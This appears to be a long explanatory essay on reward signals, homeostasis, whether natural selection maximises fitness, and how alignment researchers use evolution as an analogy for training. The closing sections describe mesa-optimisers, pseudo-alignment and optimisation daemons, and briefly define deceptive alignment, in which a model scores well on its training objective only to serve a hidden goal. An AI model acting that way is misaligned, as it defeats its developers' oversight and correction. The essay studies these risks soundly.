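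Suppose the only quantity is stored energy, h, with a set point of 10. Using squared distance, the drive is D(h) = (10 − h)², and the reward for moving from one level to the next is

r = D(before) − D(after)

| Energy before | Energy after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

Two units of energy give a hungry animal a reward of 12, a less hungry animal a reward of 4, and a full animal a negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula covers several internal quantities at once and allows other ways of measuring distance from the ideal state.

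It might seem that an animal could exploit such a system by starving itself and then enjoying a large meal. Falling from 10 to 6 costs 16, and eating back up to 10 earns 16, so without discounting the animal breaks even. But if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the meal comes one step later, the meal is worth only 14.4 at the start, and the animal loses 1.6. In general, if D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

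D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later drives small. Under this model, maximising reward and keeping the body near its set points are the same objective.

Anna would like this model because it connects reward to the state of the body and so, indirectly, to survival. But the formula would work equally well with a set point of 50 that killed the animal. Real set points are mostly compatible with life, again because of selection.

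Psychologists had already found behaviour that doesn't fit drive reduction, and Singh and colleagues list some of it. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach such a space. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Rewards learned by association fade unless the association continues, but the appeal of exploring does not. This counts against an explanation Hull's followers could give, that exploring became attractive because it had led to food in the past. So does the fact that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food.

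The optimal reward framework explains novelty-seeking more naturally than a set point for novelty, which only redescribes the behaviour unless someone can measure the need for novelty separately. In this framework, a good reward function may include both hunger and a bonus for doing something new. The simulated bird needed that bonus to find its worms.

### Sweetness without energy

The reward for sugar begins while it is still on the tongue, well before it is digested. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on that estimate.

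Saccharin makes the estimate wrong because it is sweet but provides no energy. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to get saccharin and kept consuming it, even though it did not relieve their hunger. The model can explain this. Suppose a rat's energy is at 6 and a drink tastes like two units of energy. The reward for the first drink is 12, whether it contains sugar or saccharin. Sugar raises the rat's energy to 8, so the reward for the next drink is only 4. Saccharin leaves it at 6, so the next reward is 12 again. This assumes that the rat does not learn to expect less energy from the taste, and rats that kept drinking had presumably not learned to expect much less.

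Sugar can be rewarding even when an animal can't taste its sweetness. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that lacked this ability because of a genetic change. The mice still came to prefer the place where they had drunk sugar water, and drinking it raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. They did not come to prefer the place where they had drunk a calorie-free sweetener. Some part of the body beyond the mouth must therefore detect the sugar's energy and affect the reward system.

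Sugar is rewarding because it activates sweet receptors on the tongue quickly and energy detectors more slowly. The taste contributes more to the reward when the animal is hungry. These mechanisms can work without detecting whether the animal reproduces. Sexual pleasure doesn't depend on reproduction either, since people still enjoy sex when they use contraception.

### Do animals pursue the reward signal?

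If the reward signal trains the brain, perhaps the macaque only wants figs as a means of getting that signal. An experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954 seems to support this. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, although the current satisfied no obvious need such as hunger. They soon stopped when the lever no longer delivered current. In a later experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats could choose between food and stimulation for only an hour a day, and some chose stimulation until they starved.

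These rats show that a reward signal can make an animal pursue something useless, even if doing so kills it. They don't show that the animals had wanted the signal all along, since no rat sought the current before it had felt it. Afterwards, a rat may have wanted the feeling, or it may only have wanted to press the lever, because the current had reinforced pressing. Olds and Milner's electrodes also affected many kinds of nerve fibre, so the current was not a pure reward signal.

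Outcome-devaluation experiments show more clearly what an animal is pursuing. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) gave rats two kinds of food pellet, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that they got free. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenters made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others ill after they ate the free kind. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had become ill from the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had become ill from the free ones.

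Pressing had never led to anything bad, so the rats were not just repeating reinforced actions or avoiding punished ones. They must have known which pellet the lever produced and no longer wanted it, which means the pellet was a goal they represented. In another of Adams's experiments, rats with much longer training kept pressing even after the pellets had made them ill, as if pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on the goal.

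A defender of the reward-signal view can explain the first result. A rat that wanted reward, and knew that the lever gave pellets and that pellets now gave less reward, would also stop pressing. Bernard Balleine's 1992 experiments are harder to explain this way. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then tested them when they were full. According to the homeostatic formula, food should then have been worth little. Yet the rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food while full. They seem to have relied on how good the food had been when they last ate it, and needed to taste it again to learn that it was now worth less. A rat that already knew how much reward the food would now give would not have needed to taste it.

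The result does not hold for every need. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats a salt deficiency, which they had never had before. The rats went straight to the lever and began to nibble it, before they had tasted salt while deficient. A bodily need can change what a cue is worth without any new experience of the reward.

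We can explain both cases without supposing that the animal represents its own reward signal. Balleine's rats acted on the remembered value of a food, and the salt-deprived rats acted on a cue for the salt their bodies lacked. Turner has similarly claimed that AI systems do not necessarily learn to pursue reward. For the macaque, the simplest account is that reward made it want figs, and that when it sees a fig, it usually wants the fig rather than the reward.

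## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Singh and colleagues knew what their search for a reward function maximised because they had written the fitness function F themselves. Boris thinks natural selection has an objective in much the same sense, and that biologists call it fitness. Clara doubts that any quantity rises reliably enough to count as an objective. Part of their dispute is mathematical, since we can write down how selection changes a population and check which quantities increase.

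### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for the change in the average of any trait z from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is an individual's relative fitness, the number of its offspring divided by the population's average. The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and parents with more offspring count for more. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, calls the first term "selection" and the second "transmission".

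Suppose four macaques differ in how strongly their brains reward sweetness. Two have a response of strength 2 and leave one infant each, and two have a response of strength 4 and leave three each. (For simplicity, each infant has one parent.) The average strength is 3, and the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance between strength and relative fitness is 0.5. If mutations make every infant's response 0.2 weaker than its parent's, the transmission term is −0.2. The average rises by 0.3, to 3.3.

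The equation holds for any trait in any population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield have criticised it as a mere tautology, and *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reports that the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank considers this a strength. The equation is useful for tracking what changed and why, but we can't use it to identify Boris's objective, since z could equally be leg length or the number of hairs on an ear.

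### Fisher's theorem

The result that seems to help Boris comes from choosing fitness itself as the trait. Take the simplest case, in which offspring are exact copies of their parents and each type always leaves the same number of offspring, W. Types with more offspring make up more of the next generation, so mean fitness changes from W̄ to E(W²)/W̄. The increase is

E(W²)/W̄ − W̄ = Var(W)/W̄

which is the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half the macaques leave one infant and half leave three, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so mean fitness should rise by 0.5. It does, because three-quarters of the next generation belong to the fitter type, and their mean fitness is 2.5. One generation later it is 2.8.

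Variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls in this population. It stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. Mean fitness is therefore an objective function in the full sense here, and selection raises it as reliably as gradient descent with small steps lowers a loss.

Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" also covers populations that reproduce sexually, but its claim is narrower. Fisher assigned each gene an average effect on fitness, estimated across the whole population. The *additive genetic variance* is the part of the variance in fitness that we can account for by adding up these effects. According to the theorem, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals this variance divided by mean fitness.

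The words "due to natural selection" are easy to misread. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, explains them using the product rule from calculus. Let p stand for the frequencies of the genes and b for their average effects, with p′ for the new frequencies. Then

change in mean fitness = b · Δp + p′ · Δb

Fisher attributed only the first term to natural selection. This term is the change that would occur if gene frequencies changed but each gene's effect stayed the same. He called the rest "deterioration of the environment" and included in it changes in how genes affect fitness, even those caused by selection.

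For decades, biologists read the theorem as a claim about the total change in mean fitness. Fisher objected in 1941 that he had never set out to describe how mean fitness evolves, and he was puzzled that his fellow geneticist Sewall Wright kept reading the theorem that way. When simple models showed that mean fitness could fall, many concluded that the theorem was wrong. In 1972 Price reconstructed Fisher's argument and showed that it was sound, though he was disappointed that the theorem did not establish more. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, most mathematical population geneticists now think that the theorem is true but that nobody has yet found its biological significance.

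Fisher had good reason not to claim that mean fitness keeps rising. A population that averaged 1.01 surviving offspring per individual would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* points out that populations must therefore stop growing most of the time, whatever selection does. Fisher expected worsening conditions to roughly cancel improvements in a species. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him as saying that evolutionary changes in other organisms probably mattered more than changes in climate.

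### Cooperators and defectors

Selection within a single species can also lower mean fitness. Suppose each animal meets one random partner, and the meeting determines how many offspring it leaves. When two cooperators meet, each leaves 3 offspring, and when two defectors meet, each leaves 1. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves 5. Offspring are again exact copies of their parents.

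If 90 per cent of the animals are cooperators, a cooperator can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring. A defector can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is therefore 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Because defectors leave more offspring, they become more common, and mean fitness falls:

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
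| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

It ends at 1, when only defectors are left. Nothing but selection has acted on this population.

Fisher's theorem still holds here. In the first generation, the variance in fitness divided by the mean is 0.11, so mean fitness would have risen from 2.89 to 3.00 if each type had kept its old fitness. But both types now meet more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.19.

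Gardner uses a similar case to defend the theorem. The selfish individuals are always fitter than their peers, so anyone who expects individuals to maximise their own fitness will correctly predict that selfishness spreads. He argues that the models of falling mean fitness refute only the older idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, rejects the suggestion that the theorem reveals an underlying tendency to increase mean fitness. He seems right about this population, because the spread of the defectors also makes everyone worse off. Selection never produces one of these effects without the other, even though we can separate them on paper.

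Trees may be a real example. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their light. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit.

Boris might look for another quantity that selection increases. Among the cooperators and defectors, selection increases the proportion of defectors, but saying so only restates what happened. In some populations, there isn't even a quantity of this kind. Certain bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, and they kill competitors that lack the antidote. When only protected bacteria are left, those that make the antidote but not the toxin do better because they save energy. Once the toxin is rare, bacteria that make neither do better still, and then the toxin makers can return. If the population returns to its original mixture, any score that depends only on the mixture also returns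 to its original value, so it can't have risen at every step.

### Sex, chance and selfish genes

Mean fitness can also fall when no animal's fitness depends on the others'. Suppose an animal leaves two offspring if it has gene A with B, or a with b, but only one if it has a mixed pair. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 2. If these animals mate at random and their genes are freely reshuffled, a quarter of their offspring have mixed pairs, and mean fitness falls to 1.75. Selection could not have prevented this, because each gene did equally well among the parents. Birch describes a 1964 two-gene model by Patrick Moran in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak.

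Chance also affects which genes become common. In a small population, a harmful gene can spread because the few animals without it happen to die in a storm. Biologists call such random changes genetic drift.

Some genes also spread despite harming the organisms that carry them. A male mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype can pass it to more than 90 per cent of his offspring, instead of the usual half. It therefore spreads even though mice with two copies often die or are sterile.

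### Acting as if to maximise fitness

Boris can apply his claim to individuals instead of to mean fitness. In a population of defectors, a lone cooperator would get 0, while each defector gets 1. Each defector is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Birch treats this as a separate sense of maximisation, and ecologists often rely on it. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and compare that with what it actually does. The animal doesn't have to represent fitness or try to do anything.

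The approach needs a different measure of fitness when relatives affect each other. Suppose a macaque shares food with her full sister, which costs her 0.2 offspring and gives the sister 0.5 more. Sharing lowers her own fitness, but it can still spread, because the sister is likely to carry the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours such behaviour if

rB > C

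where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is their relatedness. For full sisters r is 0.5, so rB is 0.25 and sharing can spread. For half-sisters r is 0.25 and rB is only 0.125, so it can't.

Hamilton's *inclusive fitness* turns this rule into a quantity an individual could maximise. It counts the effects of an animal's own behaviour on its offspring and on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. It leaves out whatever others did for the animal. The macaque's sharing therefore adds 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 to her inclusive fitness, but infants her sister would have had anyway don't count. Gardner emphasises that an animal controls its own inclusive fitness, whereas its number of offspring also depends on how relatives treat it. He restates Fisher's theorem for inclusive fitness and concludes that organisms should appear designed to maximise it.

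Relatedness can reverse the result of the earlier example. Suppose shared ancestry gives each animal a 50 per cent chance of meeting its own type, and it otherwise meets a random partner. When 90 per cent of the animals are cooperators, a cooperator now averages 2.85 offspring and a defector 2.80. Cooperators do better at every frequency, so they take over and mean fitness rises to 3.

Gardner also asks when selection can adapt a group as a whole. In his version of the theorem for groups, the increase in group fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in group fitness only if there is no selection within groups. Most animal groups don't meet this condition because their members compete with one another, but the Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of genetically near-identical animals, comes close.

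The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify mathematically the idea that organisms are maximising agents. His Formal Darwinism project connects the Price equation, which describes changes in gene frequency, with the theory of optimal choice. If every organism is doing the best its options allow, selection would not change the frequency of any gene now present, and no possible new variant would spread if it appeared. Grafen also argues the converse, that if both of these conditions hold, every organism is doing the best it can.

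Birch argues that neither Grafen's project nor Fisher's theorem establishes a biologically meaningful principle of maximisation. Grafen's results relate two descriptions of a population at a single time. They don't guarantee that selection will produce a population in which organisms do the best they can.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows how a population can stop short of that point. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are protected against malaria, those with two have the disease, and those with none are vulnerable to malaria. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population. Parents who each have one copy have some children with two and some with none, so many people lack the fittest combination. Peter Hammerstein compares such cases to a streetcar at a temporary stop. A new mutation might one day protect everyone and set the population moving again.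 In his theory, the final stop is a Nash equilibrium, but this applies only in the very long run, and a real population may spend most of its history at temporary stops.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha finds no general guarantee that selection will lead organisms to maximise their fitness. He argues that treating an organism as an agent with a goal makes sense only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they contribute to the same overall end. A gene that spreads by harming its carrier, as in the mice, threatens that unity.

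Gardner might reply that nobody needs one. He distinguishes the weak claim that organisms show apparent design from the strong claim that they are perfect, which he regards as plainly false. Biologists can still assume perfection as a research method. They work out what an ideal animal would do, and if a real one does something very different, they look for a drawback or constraint they overlooked. The method has been very successful, but that doesn't show that selection maximises inclusive fitness in general.

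Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions and then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. This seems the best way to rescue part of Boris's claim. For example, if a macaque's advantage from liking sweet fruit hardly depended on how many other macaques liked it, and the relevant genes combined in a simple way, then selection among the available tastes may well have increased fitness. Somebody would have to check those conditions separately for each trait, including the taste for sugar.

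### Is fitness the target or a measure?

The alignment writer Kaj Sotala makes a more basic objection. He argues that even when mean fitness rises, selection is for particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. One gene has a light version, B1, and a dark version, B2. He starts with 100 moths and lets them breed if they look light enough to him:

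| Genes | Moths | Allowed to breed |
|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 |

Each chosen moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation. The 120 copies of B1 become 5,400, and the 80 copies of B2 become 2,600. The fitness of B1 is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and that of B2 is 2,600/80 = 32.5. B1 rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent of all copies, and mean fitness rises with it.

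The breeder wanted light moths, and the two numbers measure how much he favoured the light version. It would be odd to say that he was optimising for fitness, since B2 would have had the higher fitness if he had preferred dark moths. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the trees, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. In his view, selection favoured darkness and then lightness, and calling both "fitness" hides the change. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four common definitions, and that the basic theory of evolution can be stated without it.

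One reader agreed that calling fitness the objective is sloppy but thought that a change in the favoured traits proved little. A program that learns Go by playing against other programs may first pick up a trick that beats weak opponents, then lose the habit when its opponents learn to defend against it. Its training rewards winning throughout. Sotala answered that a win at Go is always a position in which the program has more territory, whereas the bacteria were selected first for making a toxin and later for not making it. The reader replied that surviving and reproducing always looks like having many descendants.

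Both have a point, but the Go program's objective is more independent of selection than fitness is. The rules of Go determine who has won before anyone decides which version of the program to keep, whereas a variant's fitness is almost the same thing as its being kept. The two aren't identical, because a fit moth can be unlucky, and a biologist can sometimes predict fitness from a moth's colour and the bark it rests on. But whatever selection favours has high fitness by definition, so saying that selection aims at fitness rules out very little, and much less than saying that it favoured dark wings near Manchester in 1850.

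Another reader compared fitness to reward in reinforcement learning. In some standard algorithms, the reward multiplies how much the learner changes after an action. The reader therefore described reward as measuring how strongly training reinforces what the learner just did, rather than as what training selects for. The comparison is helpful, but a reward function is a rule that someone can write down in advance.

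*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* observes that evolution produced bacteria and trees as well as humans, so what selection appears to target depends on how much weight each kind of organism gets. Sotala also concludes that humans still largely pursue what selection favoured in them, but that conclusion depends on facts about humans as well as on what fitness is.

### Selection as a climb

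The resemblance to gradient descent can be made exact in the case where fitnesses are fixed. If a type has frequency q and fitness W, and change is continuous, its frequency changes at the rate

dq/dt = q(W − W̄)

Biologists call this the *replicator equation*. A type spreads if it is fitter than average. The factor q makes rare types spread slowly, so selection doesn't follow the ordinary gradient of mean fitness, which ignores how common each type is.

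Selection does take the steepest path up mean fitness if we measure distance with the Fisher metric, also called the Shahshahani metric. Under this metric, the squared length of a small change is the sum of (change in q)²/q over all types, where q is a type's frequency. With two types, moving one percentage point from a frequency of 1 per cent counts as about five times as far as moving one point from 50 per cent.

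Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to many learning algorithms by writing them all in one form:

change in parameters = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M stretches or shrinks the step in different directions, the bias b includes momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In simple gradient descent, M is a constant. In Newton's method, it depends on how sharply the performance function curves. For natural selection, the parameters are the population's average trait values, and M describes how much the traits vary and how they vary together.

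Suppose that longer legs and thicker fur would each improve a wolf's fitness by the same amount per unit, and that the two traits vary independently. If the variance in leg length is 4 and the variance in fur thickness is 1, average leg length changes four times as much as average fur thickness. If all the wolves had equally thick fur, selection could not change the average thickness, however useful thicker fur would be.

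Frank shows that, among all changes in frequency of the same length, selection makes the one that most improves performance, to a first approximation. This result resembles the proof that Boris was looking for, but its most general version defines the fitness of each type as its new frequency divided by its old one. Any change in the frequencies would then count as the steepest climb, because we calculate the slope from the change itself. Frank acknowledges this and calls the law a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

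We learn more when we know the fitnesses independently, as we do for the cooperators and defectors. There, selection takes the step that would raise mean fitness fastest if nobody's payoff changed, and the payoffs then change. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* gives a formula that separates the two effects when there are two types. If p is the proportion of cooperators,

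dp/dt = p(1 − p)[slope of mean fitness − average slope of the two types' fitnesses]

The second slope measures how much an animal of fixed type gains when cooperators become more common. At 90 per cent cooperators, the slope of mean fitness is 1.2, so more cooperation would make the population fitter. But the second slope is 3.1, so the bracket is 1.2 − 3.1 = −1.9, and cooperation declines.

In his 2026 paper, Frank also compares selection with backpropagation, the method for working out how much each parameter of a neural network contributed to an error. Both assign credit to one component while holding the others fixed. Selection changes gene frequencies according to the genes' average effects on reproductive success, much as training changes parameters according to how steeply the error changes with each one. Frank acknowledges that interactions between components interfere with this in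 both cases. The comparison helps explain how selection can produce good designs without anything calculating which gene was responsible, but it doesn't require a single score that selection raises over the long run.

### Mutation and stochastic gradient descent

Frank's comparison starts from variation that already exists. Oliver Sourbut, another alignment writer, added mutation and showed that a simplified form of natural selection behaves on average like stochastic gradient descent, the noisy version of gradient descent that engineers use to train neural networks. His conditions were:

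1. A fixed function gives every genome a fitness score.
2. A genome is a list of a fixed length, made of numbers that can vary continuously.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. One parent has two offspring, and only one of them survives to be the next parent.
6. Genomes never mix.

Suppose the genome is a single number, and one offspring has a mutation of +0.1 and the other −0.1. If higher values are slightly fitter, the first might survive 55 per cent of the time and the second the other 45 per cent. The average step is then 0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.01. On a slope twice as steep, the first might survive 60 per cent of the time, making the average step 0.02. With many numbers, the sideways steps cancel out and the average step points up the gradient. Sourbut also sketched a version for larger populations whose genomes do mix, provided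 that every mutation eventually spreads to the whole population or disappears.

A critic replied that the word "equivalence" is too strong. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from using a small random sample of the training data at each step. If every example pushes two parameters in the same direction, the noise moves them together, whereas random mutations in Sourbut's model would move them independently. The critic also thought it unsurprising that the gradient appeared. If mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the slope could give the average step a direction. Almost any method that tries small changes and keeps the better ones would also follow the gradient on average.

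Sourbut conceded that he had not shown the noise to be the same, but thought such details didn't matter for the conclusions people usually want to draw. He may be right if the conclusion is only that both processes improve a system by small local steps. The first condition, a fixed fitness function, matters more here because it requires a stable score to climb, and Clara disputes that there is one. The cooperators and defectors don't meet this condition, and neither do the toxic bacteria.

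Sourbut pointed out this limitation himself. He suggested that real selection resembles stochastic gradient descent locally, but that over longer periods it is more like self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself and the opposition changes as it learns. There are other practical differences. For example, selection changes genomes directly but what an animal learns only indirectly. Even self-play in Go has a fixed rule for who wins, though, whereas the defectors took over without such a rule, and their payoffs got worse as they spread.

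## How has alignment research used evolution as a model of training?

Frank and Sourbut compared how natural selection and gradient descent work, but alignment researchers have more often compared what the two produce. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people eat sweets, use contraception and rarely think about the frequency of their genes. AI training might likewise produce a system whose goals differ from those its developers trained it for. Some writers conclude only that this is possible, while others conclude that it will happen by default and end in catastrophe, a claim that needs much more support than the example of humans provides.

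### Cookies and shards of desire

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms carry out adaptations that worked for their ancestors rather than maximise fitness. The human taste for sugar and fat, for example, has not changed now that calories are plentiful. Yudkowsky argued that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* similarly argues that if taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

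Yudkowsky compared a taste bud to a screwdriver. A screwdriver's designer meant it to turn screws, but it will not change shape to fit a different kind of screw, because the designer's intention is not inside the tool.

Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection had not produced creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness. He thought such creatures were possible in principle. Even without hunger, they would eat because they had worked out that they need food to reproduce. They would not bother with sex that involved contraception.

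He gave two reasons why humans are not like this. The first, which Samuelson and Swinkels also gave, is that people did not know the main causes of reproductive success, which biologists have only recently worked out. The second is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. A small change was then enough to make brains plan for the rewards they already had, whereas planning for fitness would have required rebuilding the whole system. In Yudkowsky's phrase, one utility function "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", so humans have many separate desires instead of the single goal of fitness.

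Neither essay was about training AI, and the second reason is hard to apply there. Yudkowsky says that a human engineer would have seen the chance to rebuild the system and taken it. AI developers are human engineers, but they leave most of the work to gradient descent, which changes an existing network little by little. His explanation alone doesn't show whether the outcome of training depends more on the engineers or on the method.

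### Daemons

The comparison with AI is older than these essays. Wei Dai posted a similar idea in December 2003, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016, gives a fuller version, in which a system under heavy optimisation can itself become an optimiser, called a *daemon*. Its example is humans, whose brains at first pursued goals that correlated with reproduction. Then people began to share what they had learned, their abilities grew quickly, and the correlation was no longer reliable.

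The article's main concern was a part of an AI rather than the whole of it. Suppose an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, tunes one of its own components very hard. The component might become an optimiser and take over, and it might then maximise something that used to go along with the amount of available memory. To prevent this, Arbital wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever optimisation takes place:

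- The optimisation is too weak to create a daemon.
- The component is too limited to contain one.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating one.
- Any optimiser that the AI creates shares all its goals and safety properties.

Arbital also argued that although humans are more humane than natural selection, this gives no reason to expect an AI's daemons to be humane.

### Red doors

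Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon", which had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, because they thought it could mislead by making an optimiser sound too much like a person. In their terms, the *base optimiser* is the process that selects a model, usually some form of gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the criterion by which it selects. If the model is itself an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa", which they give as Greek for "below", is their opposite of "meta".) The mesa-optimiser is the trained model itself, not a smaller agent inside it. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective the base optimiser found that gave good results in training.

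Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The base objective gives it one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so an objective that gives one point for reaching something red would produce the same scores.

Suppose the doors are the only red objects in 1,000 training mazes. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things both score 1,000, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. The agents then enter 100 new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If both navigate as well as before, the first agent scores 100 and the second may score nothing. Hubinger and colleagues write that an agent's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

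They call the second agent *pseudo-aligned*, because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in every situation the agent may meet later. The first agent is *robustly aligned* if the agreement holds in those situations too. Fodor's frogs posed the same problem, because nearly every small dark moving thing in their pond was a fly. Developers can address the problem by choosing the training mazes, an option that did not exist for the frogs' pond, but they would first have to realise that colour might matter. If they then gave 50 of the 1,000 mazes blue doors, the agent that pursued red things would score at most 950, and training could favour the other one.

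An observer who saw the agent only in the training mazes could not tell which objective it had, because its behaviour would fit both. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the mesa-objective determines what a mesa-optimiser does after training. The base objective shaped the agent but no longer affects its behaviour.

A mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective is a failure of *inner alignment*. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the programmers want and the base objective they write down. Suppose they want an agent that can leave a burning building, and they reward it for reaching doors. If the agent runs to a cupboard door, outer alignment has failed, because the agent earns the reward without leaving the building. If it runs to a red fire extinguisher instead, inner alignment has failed, because the agent has learned to pursue something other than doors.

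### Where evolution fits in

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate inner alignment:

| Role | The maze | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimiser | Training algorithm | Natural selection |
| Base objective | Reach a door | Inclusive genetic fitness |
| Mesa-optimiser | Trained agent, if it searches for routes | Human brain |
| Mesa-objective | Perhaps "reach something red" | Whatever people plan for, such as food, sex or knowledge |
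| Distribution shift | Blue doors | Contraception and shops full of sweets |

Outer alignment has no counterpart in the last column, because nobody intended anything by natural selection.

Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the criterion that the mesa-optimiser uses to choose between its possible outputs. In a macaque, that would be a represented goal, such as reaching a fig, rather than the built-in reward function. When people say that evolution "gave us" a goal that differs from fitness, they may mean either one.

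Human evolution also includes no clear example of *deceptive alignment*, which Hubinger and colleagues consider one of the most dangerous possibilities. A deceptively aligned model learns what the base objective is and scores well on it only as a means to some other goal. Early humans could not have done this with inclusive fitness, because none of them had the concept.

### Why training might produce an optimiser

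A trained model doesn't have to use search. It can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following simple rules, and plants also survive without searching. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, and they use a toy model to show why.

They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different way of acting. The base optimiser has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a system that can do x bits of searching for itself, and divides the rest among the N situations as ready-made tuning. The total in each situation is then

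(P − f(x))/N + x

Only the tuning is divided by N, because the system can direct all its own searching at whichever situation it is in. The base optimiser picks the x that makes the total largest. If P is 100 and f(x) is x², for example, the results are:

| Kinds of situation | System's own search | Ready-made tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

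With two kinds of situation, nearly all the optimization comes from tuning, but with 20, the system does all of it. In this model, natural selection could give plants only simple responses because it had to spread its tuning over many circumstances, while humans can work out what to do in a place none of their ancestors saw.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also note that evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while deep learning sets a network's weights directly. Selecting indirectly favours compact general procedures such as search, so in this respect at least, evolution was more likely than AI training to produce an optimiser.

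### The footnote

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and add that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". An existence proof shows only that something is possible. If natural selection produced one kind of planner that does not pursue fitness, then such a thing can happen, but we can't infer from that one case how often it happens or whether gradient descent is likely to do it.

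The rest of their paper is similarly cautious. In 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but they did not know whether future ones would. They thought pseudo-alignment might prove easy or very hard to fix.

### The sharp left turn

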